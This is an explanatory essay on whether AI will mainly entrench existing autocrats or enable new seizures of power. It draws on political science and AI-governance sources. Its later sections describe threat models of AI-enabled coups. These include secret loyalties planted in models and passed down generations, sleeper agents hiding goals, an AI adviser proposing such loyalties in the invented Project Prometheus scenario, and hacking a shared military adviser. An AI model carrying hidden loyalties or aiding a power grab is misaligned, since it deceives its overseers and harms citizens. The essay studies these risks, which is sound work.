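# AI and the Concentration of Power: Entrenched Autocrats or New Seizures

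## The two outcomes, and how rulers hold and lose power today

The concentration of power through artificial intelligence is a subject in AI governance, the study of how societies can control the building and use of AI. The central worry is that people who command very capable AI systems could use them to rule without anyone else's consent, and eventually without anyone else's help. Writers on the subject consider two outcomes. Rulers who already have unchecked power, such as those in Russia, Iran or the Gulf monarchies, could use AI to keep it indefinitely. Or someone could use AI to seize unchecked power in a country where nobody has it today. Both happen without AI, as two sitting presidents show.

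Teodoro Obiang Nguema Mbasogo has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 3 August 1979, when he overthrew his uncle, Francisco Macías Nguema, a dictator who had proclaimed himself president for life. According to Infobae's *El dictador que ganó todas las elecciones* (2026), Obiang had run the regime's most notorious prison and then risen to the defence ministry, from which he organised the coup. A firing squad shot Macías less than five hours after he was sentenced. Obiang has since won every presidential election with more than 93% of the vote, and his son is vice-president. In 2023 his government dissolved an opposition party, whose leader received a 29-year prison sentence. EFE's *Teodoro Obiang celebra el papel del partido gobernante en su 40 aniversario*, a July 2026 report, describes him, at 84, as the world's longest-serving president.

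Nayib Bukele came to power in El Salvador in 2019 by winning an ordinary election, under a constitution that barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. W Radio's *¿Bukele puede reelegirse por tercera vez?* (2026) describes how that bar was removed. In September 2021 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court, whose previous judges had been dismissed and replaced, allowed immediate re-election. Bukele won again in February 2024. On 31 July 2025 the legislature, which his party dominates, abolished term limits, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, dropped the run-off vote and brought the 2029 election forward to February 2027. He registered for a third term on 19 November 2026. Polls give him 55% to 70%, according to The Straits Times' *El Salvador's Bukele expected to seek unprecedented third term as leader* (2026), and his government rejects the charge that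 he rules without checks. Colón and Ramazzini (2026), in *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition*, found in August that only two challengers had come forward, from parties that together could not expect 3% of the vote, though by November there were four challengers.

### Entrenchment, seizure, coup, self-coup and backsliding

An incumbent autocrat is a ruler or ruling group that already governs without free and fair elections it could lose. *Entrenchment* is a lasting fall in the chance that such a regime ends or reforms. Long rule does not prove entrenchment. Obiang has held office for 47 years, but he may have run a serious risk of overthrow in every one of them. New surveillance tools would entrench his regime if they produced a lasting cut in its yearly chance of ending from, say, one in twenty to one in a hundred, but a harsher crackdown that left that chance unchanged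 would not.

The risk is entrenchment of the regime, which can outlive its ruler. Autocracy in Equatorial Guinea survived Macías's fall in 1979, and the researcher Ana Lúcia Sá, quoted by Infobae, sees continuity between his government and the junta that shot him.

A *seizure of power* is the taking of unchecked control by someone who did not have it, by any route. The best-studied route is the *coup*, an illegal seizure of the state by soldiers or other insiders, by force or the threat of it. Powell and Thyne, political scientists who keep a running list of coups since 1950, count an event as a coup attempt only if it is "illegal and overt", comes from the military or other elites inside the state, and aims to remove the sitting executive. They count the attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. According to the manuscript *Leadership Transitions and Survival*,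 most scholars now use this definition.

The list's boundaries matter for AI. In the article that introduced it, Powell and Thyne (2011) leave out Argentina in 1959, when the army forced President Frondizi's whole cabinet to resign, because Frondizi himself stayed in office. They also require the plotter to belong to the state, a middle position between scholars who count only soldiers as perpetrators and those who count any organised faction. The head of an AI company who seized control of a government from outside would therefore not have carried out a coup in their sense, though writers on AI often use the word for that case.

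Their definition also doesn't fit a president who frees himself from the checks on his own office, since he unseats no executive. This is a *self-coup*, in which an elected head of government seizes power by overriding the constitution to stay in office or rule alone. *Backsliding* is slower. It removes the checks on an elected government step by step, often by legal means. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"* (2026) treats the word as a synonym of "autocratization", the term that specialists prefer. Backsliding amounts to a seizure only once the leader can no longer be voted out.

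El Salvador is hard to place on this scheme. Bukele's critics think the 2021 ruling contradicted the plain text of the constitution, which gives them grounds to call it a self-coup carried out through the court. People who accept the court's authority will see backsliding, or simply a popular president. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at Gothenburg, already classes the country as an autocracy that holds elections. On that classification, the seizure is over, and a third term would be a case of an incumbent entrenching himself.

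### Why every ruler needs other people

Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), argues that two conflicts shape every dictatorship. The ruler is in conflict with the population he shuts out of power, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian control, and with the allies he governs with, which is the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Both exist because dictators rarely command enough resources to rule alone. Bashar al-Asad, who had trained as an eye doctor, became president of Syria in 2000 with the backing of old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and Baath Party officials whom his father had gathered to support him. Such a group is a *ruling coalition*, meaning the people who support a dictator and, together with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival.

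Dealings inside the coalition are dangerous because no independent authority can enforce agreements between its members. If a dictator breaks a promise to share power with his generals, they have no court to go to, and violence is the last resort on both sides. Their only effective leverage is the threat to remove him. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik models the result as a contest in which the dictator uses his position to gain power at his allies' expense and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat is an imperfect deterrent because allies can seldom be sure that a rebellion would succeed. Even a small doubt lets the dictator take a little more power, which makes the next rebellion harder.

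In most dictatorships the ruler and his allies continue to balance each other, a condition Svolik calls contested autocracy. Occasionally a ruler wins enough of these small contests that no ally can credibly threaten him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat and expects the type to be rare. The standard example is Stalin after the purges. Where allies can still threaten the ruler, they often remove him. Svolik could establish how 303 dictators lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed 205 of them. Obiang's uncle lost power this way.

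Controlling the population takes people too. Rulers buy off some of their subjects and repress others, and large-scale repression requires soldiers. This gives the soldiers power over the ruler, because they can refuse to put down a crowd or turn their weapons on him. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator of Romania, called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest, but the crowd turned against him. He offered higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the crowd. Protests spread across the country and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

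Other rulers have tried to escape this dependence, though doing so has drawbacks. Svolik points to Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who kept his army small and poorly equipped, and to Mao, who insisted that the Party control the army. A ruler who faces organised and violent opposition may have to depend on his soldiers, and soldiers who know they are indispensable ask for more. Egypt's military controls many commercial enterprises.

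An elected leader who wants to rule alone also needs the cooperation of the judges who must approve his candidacy, the officials who count votes and the police who would have to hold back a crowd. Any of them can refuse, but this protects against a takeover only if they are willing to do so. In El Salvador, Bukele got the cooperation he needed from a court and 57 legislators.

### The premise about AI

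Constitutions provide for courts and term limits, but rulers also face a check that nobody designed. They need people to carry out their orders, and a general can refuse to fire or a clerk can mislay an order. Most of the debate on AI and power starts from the premise that this could change. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police, censors and officials, and if they obeyed whoever commanded them, a ruler could govern without people who might refuse.

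80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, makes the argument plainly in its profile *Extreme power concentration*. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and their employers had to persuade them that the work was at least acceptable. With enough capable AI, a small group might seize a government without other human help. 80,000 Hours also argues that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. That reason would weaken if AI companies came to supply most of a state's revenue. In Svolik's terms, a ruler would have less need to buy off the population and, with automated forces, less to fear from repressing it.

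The premise depends on several conditions, any of which could fail. The systems have to be good enough at the work, including the physical work of coercion. They have to obey the ruler even when his orders conflict with the law. And control over them has to be limited to a few people, which 80,000 Hours acknowledges is uncertain. If many firms stay close to the frontier and sell what they build, people outside the government will have capable AI too. The premise could also be only partly true. A ruler who replaced half of his security service with software would still depend on the other half, though he could keep the half he trusted.

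As it stands, the premise favours neither outcome. If it holds, a dictator would no longer depend on an army that could refuse him, as Ceaușescu's did, and a would-be dictator in a democracy would not have to recruit accomplices. 80,000 Hours focuses on the would-be dictator, reasoning that coups almost never happen in mature democracies today and that AI could make them possible. It adds that whoever seized power would probably use the same advantage to entrench the new regime.

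### Regimes and people at the end of 2025

V-Dem draws on the ratings of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. For an electoral democracy it requires free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage, open competition between parties and reasonable freedom of speech. A liberal democracy also has effective legislative and judicial checks on the executive and a strong rule of law. An electoral autocracy holds elections that fall short of the standard, and a closed autocracy offers no genuine multiparty contest for the top office. Nord and colleagues give these figures for the end of 2025:

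| Regime type | Countries | People (billions) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 2.3 | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 3.8 | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 1.6 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 0.6 | 7% |

There are 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74% of humanity lives under autocracy. Twenty-one countries are so close to the line between the two groups that errors in the ratings could have put them on the wrong side, so Nord and colleagues allow for 74 to 95 democracies and 84 to 105 autocracies.

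The population figures depend heavily on a few large countries. Our World in Data, a research publisher that uses the same classification, estimates that 3.9 billion people lived in democracies in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that drop. Counting India as a democracy would split the world's population much more evenly between democracies and autocracies. The United States remains a democracy in the table, but in 2025 it lost the "liberal" label for the first time in over 50 years.

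Nord and colleagues also describe autocratic states becoming more autocratic, with the number of closed autocracies rising from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. This is evidence of repression, but only indirectly of entrenchment, because a regime may abolish elections either because it is strong or because it fears losing them.

### Likelihood, harm and attention

People tend to conflate which of the two outcomes is more likely, which would do more harm, and which gets more attention from writers on AI risk. The more likely outcome is not necessarily the more harmful one, or the one that gets more attention.

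"Likelier" could refer to the chance in a typical country or to the chance that the outcome happens somewhere. If each of the 92 autocracies had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of becoming permanent through AI, the outcome would be improbable for any one of them, but the chance that at least one became permanent would be about 60%. The same arithmetic applies to seizures in the 87 democracies. A higher probability of one outcome also doesn't require a lower probability of the other, since both could happen, in different countries or one after the other in the same country.

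Harm needs its own estimate, because it depends on who rules, over how many people, for how long and with what reach abroad. The usual way to combine harm with likelihood is to multiply them. In an invented example, an entrenchment has a 30% chance and does one unit of harm, while a seizure in a leading AI power has a 2% chance and does fifty units. The expected harm is 0.3 for the entrenchment and 1 for the seizure, so the seizure deserves more concern even though entrenchment is fifteen times as likely. Someone who agreed with both probabilities but put the harm of the seizure at ten units would get an expected harm of 0.2 for it, and would conclude that entrenchment deserves more concern.

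The attention an outcome receives also depends on what more work would achieve. 80,000 Hours rates the scale of a problem separately from how many people already work on it and how far effort could solve it, and knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration. A writer could believe that entrenchment in existing autocracies is both likelier and worse than new seizures of power, and still write about seizures because she can reach an American laboratory or legislature but not a Gulf court. Another could neglect existing autocracies merely because he has never lived in one. Readers can't tell these reasons apart from the papers alone, so the number of pages on an outcome is weak evidence of its probability.

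## The case that AI mainly helps existing autocrats stay in power

The argument for entrenchment is that an incumbent autocrat already has a working apparatus of control, which AI only has to improve. He commands the police and the army, his officials hold files on the whole population, and no court will stop him. He also has a strong motive to keep power, since rulers who fall often lose their freedom or their lives. He can introduce AI one ministry at a time and replace a system the following year if it performs badly. Someone who wants to seize power in a democracy has to build an equivalent apparatus in secret and will probably get only one attempt.

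An autocrat doesn't need his own AI industry either. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a trade in tools of repression among China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Venezuela and companies connected to them. Western products circulate in this market too.

An autocrat's legal freedom is an advantage, though a smaller one than it first appears. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries. Amsterdam's officials dismantled their system for detecting welfare fraud after a series of bias audits. Sfera, the facial-recognition system in Moscow's metro, faces no such risk because Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the security services and the police. But American licence-plate cameras and British facial-recognition vans are also spreading under weak oversight.

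### Finding dissent in communications

A police force that taps a million phones needs people to listen, and a shortage of listeners protects most callers. AI could end that shortage by transcribing, translating and sorting the intercepted messages, camera footage and administrative records that the ruler supplies.

AI-assisted surveillance can take very few staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations using its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, highlighted in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a single consultant to Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators. Users in China compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners with the models,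 according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026).

Recordings also let the police identify people after the fact. In February 2026 a 15-year-old in Stavropol Krai wrote the name of the dead Russian opposition leader Navalny on a bus stop. Global Voices reports that the district was under police monitoring and that she received 70 hours of compulsory labour. Police also use Sfera preventively. Muscovites who had attended past protests told investigators that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before anyone had planned a new protest.

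Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that "powerful AI" could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He uses the term to mean systems that are more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and run in millions of copies.

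The weak point in this case is that AI systems make errors when they predict who is dangerous. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that any such system needs a threshold, and that every threshold has a drawback. Suppose a country has 20 million adults, of whom 2,000 are organising against the regime. A system that flags 95% of the organisers and only 1% of everyone else would list 1,900 organisers and about 200,000 harmless people. Arresting them all would create enemies. A stricter threshold might reduce the number of harmless people flagged to 2,000, but the system might then miss more than half of the organisers.

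Better models would reduce both kinds of error. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better models could not remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt, and officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. This is a good objection to the claim that AI makes repression precise, but it has less force when a ruler doesn't need precision. Sania and colleagues found that the Chinese police platform in Xinjiang gathers data with advanced computer vision but selects people for detention by simple rules. A state that targets a minority may be able to tolerate many errors.

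### Censorship and personalised propaganda

Autocrats have long censored what people write. AI also lets them influence what people read and, eventually, the assistants people ask for advice. This requires control over the platforms and the models. Since March 2022, China has required major platforms to file details of their recommendation algorithms in a state registry, and it requires human review of politically sensitive functions in generative AI.

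Lopez, in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China’s Ethnic Unity Law*, distinguishes policing speech from producing state propaganda, and finds the policing weaker than most observers assume. The models he tested would still write hate speech when he asked in Kazakh or Mongolian. People also find ways around censors. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against pandemic lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words for the police to suppress.

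Amodei worries more about AI-produced propaganda. He imagines a personal AI agent that knows its user for years and gradually shapes all of his opinions, and he thinks much stronger models could "essentially" brainwash many people into accepting a level of repression that most populations would resist. His evidence is that people already form romantic attachments to chatbots and sometimes develop delusions with them. This shows that chatbots can influence some users, but not that a government could steer a whole population towards one belief, especially a population that knows who runs the assistant. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay from Georgetown University, suggests an easier route. A flood of trivial and fake material could distract people and teach them to dismiss true reports along with false ones, so a ruler wouldn't need to persuade them of anything.

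### Coercion that needs few people

Soldiers can refuse an order, as the Romanian army did in 1989. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a second check on a ruler, who cannot do too much harm to the people his soldiers come from because an angry army can stand aside while others overthrow him. Automation weakens both checks, because a ruler can buy drones, robots and the software to direct them, and this force has no family ties to the population.

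Software can replace specialists as well as ordinary soldiers. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously required scarce, highly trained experts. One of the evaluated skills is locating people from fragments of information, which secret police also do when hunting fugitives.

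So far, every ruler still needs human police to control a capital city. Amodei himself notes that most of the weapons now used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. A ruler who did acquire a fully autonomous force would depend on the engineers who maintain it and the firms that supply its parts. These people would be far fewer than the soldiers they replaced, so he could pay them better and watch them more closely, but each of them could do him far more damage than a single soldier could.

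### Watching the ruling coalition

Svolik's count of how dictators lost office suggests that insiders are the main danger to them. If so, surveillance of a few thousand officers, officials and magnates might help a ruler more than surveillance of the whole population. Disloyal insiders are hard to identify because of what political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. As *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) describes it, a ruler can repress people until they are too frightened to dissent, but he then finds it harder to tell who would try to remove him. Generals who fear him all profess loyalty, but a ruler who could read their messages and track their movements and bank transfers would not have to rely on what they tell him.

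Even modestly effective AI surveillance could strengthen dictators, because in Svolik's model a dictator gains power whenever his allies doubt that a coup would work. Surveillance would raise that doubt even if it never uncovered a plot, because officers who suspect that AI is monitoring them may never discuss one. More dictators could then become established autocrats, as Stalin did.

However, someone has to run the system. The head of the service that watches the generals learns everyone's secrets, possibly including the ruler's, and is well placed to edit what the ruler sees. The ruler could remove him and rely on the software's reports, but he would then have to trust whoever built and configured it. Even if the system worked, it would protect the ruler more than the regime, which can survive his fall.

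### Handling succession

When an autocrat dies, his heir has to win the cooperation of people who owed their positions to the old ruler, as Bashar al-Asad did with his father's comrades. If software did much of the coercive work, an heir could control the security apparatus by inheriting the authority to command it, along with its files on possible rivals. He would need fewer of his predecessor's allies, and they would have fewer chances to bargain or rebel during the handover.

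This mechanism is only theoretical, since no ruler has yet passed an automated security service to a successor. It also creates a new danger, because a service that obeys whoever holds authority gives rivals a reason to fight for control during a succession. Rulers would still be reluctant to name a successor, since an heir with access to the system could use it to take power before the ruler died.

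### Revenue that no longer depends on citizens' work

A *rentier state* gets most of its income from selling a resource such as oil, and little from taxing what its people produce. It can finance its police and buy public acquiescence without depending on taxpayers, and its economy needs few of the professionals who might organise against it. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), argues that AI could put every state in this position. Like 80,000 Hours, Drago and Laine expect governments to lose their selfish reason for looking after citizens once the revenue comes from AI companies. Citizens who couldn't withhold their labour or their taxes would also lose much of their power to make demands. By their figures, oil supplies about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes of every kind supplied 11.5% in the average rich economy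 in 2022. They propose watching for rich countries' budgets to become like Saudi Arabia's.

Rentier rulers don't all treat their citizens alike, and Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler from the 1970s onward. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Obiang's Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and that better surveillance and autonomous drones would remove the threat that produced them. Both rulers lasted, so income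 that doesn't depend on citizens seems compatible with long rule whether or not the ruler provides for them.

The oil analogy also suggests that AI would help existing autocrats more than new ones. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and kept it afterwards, and Drago and Laine cite research finding that oil made most states less democratic, but not those that were already fairly democratic. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, its worst political effects should appear in countries where people already could not vote the ruler out.

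It is uncertain how far AI works like oil. A LessWrong commenter objected that *The Intelligence Curse* relies on Norway and the Congo, which differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of institutions. The commenter also thought that the essays' picture of a frozen social order assumes that AI progress stops once AI can do every job, with a few owners all at about the same level. Most autocrats would also be paying American or Chinese companies to use their AI, whereas an oil state owns its oil and earns money from it. The argument therefore fits China, and perhaps the Gulf monarchies with their new data centres, much better than Belarus or Equatorial Guinea.

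### Why rulers shared power, and whether they still would

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, asks why rulers ever gave up power willingly. He reviews the research on democratisation and finds that elites usually had selfish reasons. They needed mass armies, and European states introduced most of their universal-suffrage laws around major wars. They needed educated workers. In some places economic growth had narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so that elites had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution. Transformative AI, meaning AI that automates labour on a large scale, could favour autocracy in five ways:

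- Rulers would have less reason to give the population a vote, because they would need fewer soldiers and perhaps fewer educated workers.
- Autocrats could process information and make decisions better, which has been a key weakness of theirs.
- AI could give disproportionate power to those with the fewest scruples about deploying it.
- A military advantage could make coups less likely and autocracy less costly.
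- Rising inequality could reduce the chance of further democratisation.

Von Knebel writes about the decline of democracies, but the first and last items apply at least as strongly to countries that are still autocracies. If his history is right, Russia or Saudi Arabia might one day democratise because their rulers came to need something from their people, but AI could remove that need first. He thinks elites might still provide basic services, as the Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all because they would have popular support.

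The evidence is secondhand and, as he says, limited because modern democracies are few and young. He adds that if autonomous weapons became cheap enough for rebels to own, rulers might once again have to appease the people they govern.

### Amodei's four tools and his ranking

Amodei names four AI tools that could enable, entrench or expand autocracy: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda, and strategic decision-making. He describes the last as a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a government on diplomacy, war and the use of the other three.

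He then ranks the actors he worries about by severity, based on their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression.

| Rank | Actor | Why Amodei worries | What limits the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the United States in AI, autocratic, and already running a high-tech surveillance state | China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity |
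| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards against turning them on its own people | Legal safeguards, though these are eroding in some countries |
| 3 | Non-democratic countries with large data centres | The government could seize the data centres and use the AI inside them | They have no companies that build frontier models, and most are less repressive than China |
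| 4 | AI companies | They control data centres and models, and some reach tens or hundreds of millions of users | They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state |

He writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome" in China and in other autocracies to which the Party exports surveillance technology. This is a strong claim, though he hedges it with "may" and doesn't estimate the likelihood. It supports the view that AI will entrench autocrats unless someone intervenes.

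The ranking supports that view less clearly. China comes first partly because Amodei fears that it could use AI to dominate other countries, a danger beyond the survival of its regime. Democracies come second, ahead of every autocracy except China. A small autocracy that buys Chinese cameras could be very likely to entrench itself and still rank low, because it would threaten few people outside its borders. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his main remedy, denying China chips and data centres, would hold back his own company's competitors.

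### From more control to indefinite rule

More control can keep a regime in power longer without making its rule permanent. A regime with a one-in-twenty chance of ending each year has about an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. If AI cut the yearly risk to one in a hundred, that chance would rise to about 60%, a large gain for the ruler and a loss for his subjects that would last most of a lifetime. Yet the same regime would have less than a 1% chance of lasting five hundred years. For better-than-even odds of lasting that long, it would have to keep the yearly risk at about one in a thousand through every war, famine and change of leader.

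The yearly risk also combines several dangers. Suppose that, of the original five percentage points, three came from insiders, one from popular revolt, and one from foreign war or economic collapse. A ruler who used AI to eliminate every insider plot would still face a 2% risk each year and have only about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. The mechanisms have to work together to reduce the other dangers too, since surveillance, for example, does little for a government that has lost a war.

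Digital controls also have to keep working. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle of tightening and abrupt loosening in China, which they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials enforced strict pandemic controls for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. The Party made a concession and remained in power, so the episode is weaker evidence against autocrats' staying power than it looks, but it shows that a population can still surprise a state with extensive digital controls.

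Anthropic stopped the surveillance operations it found, so any government that relies on a foreign company's model risks losing access to it. But Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and modify, and nobody can withdraw a copy already running on a government's own computers. A government using such a copy would have to worry about falling behind instead of being cut off.

Amodei's best argument that autocratic control could last is that several powers could each have strong AI, with none able to conquer the others. Each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. People who live under surveillance ordinarily learn how it works and find ways around it, but they would no longer gain ground over time if the state's AI learned faster than they did. Whether control lasted would then depend on whether the state kept its advantage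 in AI. Downloadable models would give dissidents some help, but a model on a laptop is much weaker than one a state can run in a data centre.

Even if the gap were permanent, the regime could still end from within, because the ruler's successors would control the apparatus and one of them might choose to dismantle it. To prevent this, the founder would have to build systems that refused such an order, which would deny his successors the obedience on which his own power rested.

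## The case that the main danger is a new seizure of power

AI that obeys whoever commands it could help a person take power as well as keep it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the AI strategy researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. They call all such seizures coups, using the word more broadly than Powell and Thyne do. Their "executive coup" is a self-coup.

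Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups. Davidson and his colleagues attribute this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. Someone who wants to overthrow the government has to change many minds at once, and an automated army would remove that obstacle.

The argument concerns AI far stronger than any that existed in April 2025. Such systems would outperform the best human experts, for the same amount of computation, at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and other skills useful for taking power. According to the paper, many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years. The paper estimates that if the systems were as efficient as the human brain, an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each copy would work around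 the clock and might do a month's thinking in a day. A plotter could have thousands of specialists without recruiting anyone who might report the plot.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI system has *singular loyalty* if it openly puts obedience to one person or small group above the law or the institution. This can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances obey an illegal order from him.

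It would be hard for developers to write a rule that keeps military AI from helping with a coup. In 2025 military AI followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for checking that the instructions were legal. To stop a coup, an autonomous weapon would have to refuse an order that its commander insists is legal, and armies may not want software to make that judgment. An instruction to obey the law also wouldn't settle what the weapon should do when a court and a president accuse each other of breaking it. In AXRP's *46*, an August 2025 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on risks from AI, Davidson said that current American law might permit robots that simply obey the president. He thought such robots would violate the Constitution's intent, since its drafters made no provision for a robot army.

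A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent user. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one, especially after he has replaced his staff with AI systems that obey him. He could order those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass the loyalty to the next, until the company's models were designing military equipment. Army inspectors might examine the equipment carefully and still find nothing, because the loyalty had entered the company's models long before the army bought anything.

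Researchers have already built simple versions, known as sleeper agents, which hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Davidson and his colleagues thought this kind of deception was easy to discover, and that planting it in a prominent model would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. They expected this protection to weaken once AI systems could do the work themselves.

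The remaining risk factor is *exclusive access* to capabilities that help in seizing power. The number of companies at the frontier may shrink as costs rise, and the paper cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals, and a government might merge them all into one national project for security. Access could also narrow inside a company, where leaders may withhold advanced hacking or weapons research capabilities from the public and most employees but keep access themselves. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and once progress accelerates, a few months could mean a very large gap in ability. When the paper was written, no rule required a company to disclose what its unreleased models could do.

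These risk factors reinforce one another. An executive whose internal systems openly obey him can use them to plant hidden loyalties in the systems he sells. A president with sole access to a highly capable AI adviser can ask it how to get the army to accept loyal robots, and whether the robots are loyal enough. A secretly loyal system can help its master fully and perform badly for everyone else, so he has exclusive access to its full abilities even if other people use the same product. One safeguard may fail because another is missing. For example, auditors can't reliably check for hidden loyalties if the only AI good enough to help them comes from the company they are auditing.

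### From loyal machines to control of a state

Once an army relied heavily on autonomous weapons, a commander they openly obeyed could turn them against the government, and so could an executive they had secretly been designed to obey. A group with much better hacking tools than the defenders could also take them over. If one company's AI had designed most of the weapons in a hurry, many of them might share the same flaws, which would make it more plausible to hack a whole army at once. The paper also considers a private force built in secret. Building an army normally takes many people a long time, so somebody would notice, but the paper argues that AI engineers and automated factories could do it quickly and without human witnesses.

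Davidson argues that a plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, drawing on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups. In Singh's account, soldiers don't want to fight one another and prefer to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station. Davidson infers that a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A seemingly cautious rule that robots should stand down when people dispute who is in charge could therefore help the plotter.

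AI could also strengthen an elected leader who never uses the army. Governments leave some legal powers unused for lack of staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws strictly against his opponents and ignore the same offences by his supporters. He could also use it to replace officials who delay or refuse his orders, which would be most dangerous in bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of the same process without AI. It was a healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. Such leaders usually have to outmanoeuvre courts, legislatures and rival parties over many years. Davidson thinks that struggle would become much less even if only one side had excellent AI advice.

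Officers planning an ordinary military coup would benefit too. In another of the paper's scenarios, most of an army's personnel consult the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad military support. By Singh's reasoning, that message could be enough to create the support it describes.

### Project Prometheus, step by step

Forethought uses an invented American official, Dr Nathan Reeves, to illustrate how the three risk factors combine. Each step of his story requires its own assumptions.

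| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| In 2030 the US government puts frontier AI development and compute under one authority, Project Prometheus, and gives Reeves broad power to run it | Washington centralises AI and leaves one official with little oversight |
| The project builds AI that can improve itself, and Reeves replaces its human researchers with systems that answer only to him | AI can do nearly all AI research, and nobody stops him from removing the staff |
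| Reeves fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. His private AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he agrees | The adviser has no effective rule against helping, and each generation of AI passes on the loyalty intact |
| Outside testers find nothing | No rival has AI good enough to expose the loyalty, and no employee or stored record reveals it |
| The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communications built with the project's AI | The military automates widely and depends on one supplier |
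| The president moves to escalate a foreign conflict. Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state | The systems really are loyal to Reeves, and the remaining human forces cannot or will not resist |

Reeves doesn't start out wanting to rule. He takes control of the systems because he distrusts the people who would otherwise command them, and uses that control when he thinks the president is about to do something disastrous. A seizure could come from someone who sees himself as preventing harm, so screening officials for obvious ambition would not be enough.

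Davidson sees a serious technical obstacle in the military step. An army would have hundreds of kinds of equipment running on hundreds of specialised AI systems, and the secret loyalty would have to survive in enough of them to matter. Human contractors or weaker AI might notice something odd in the designs. He thinks this might be impossible.

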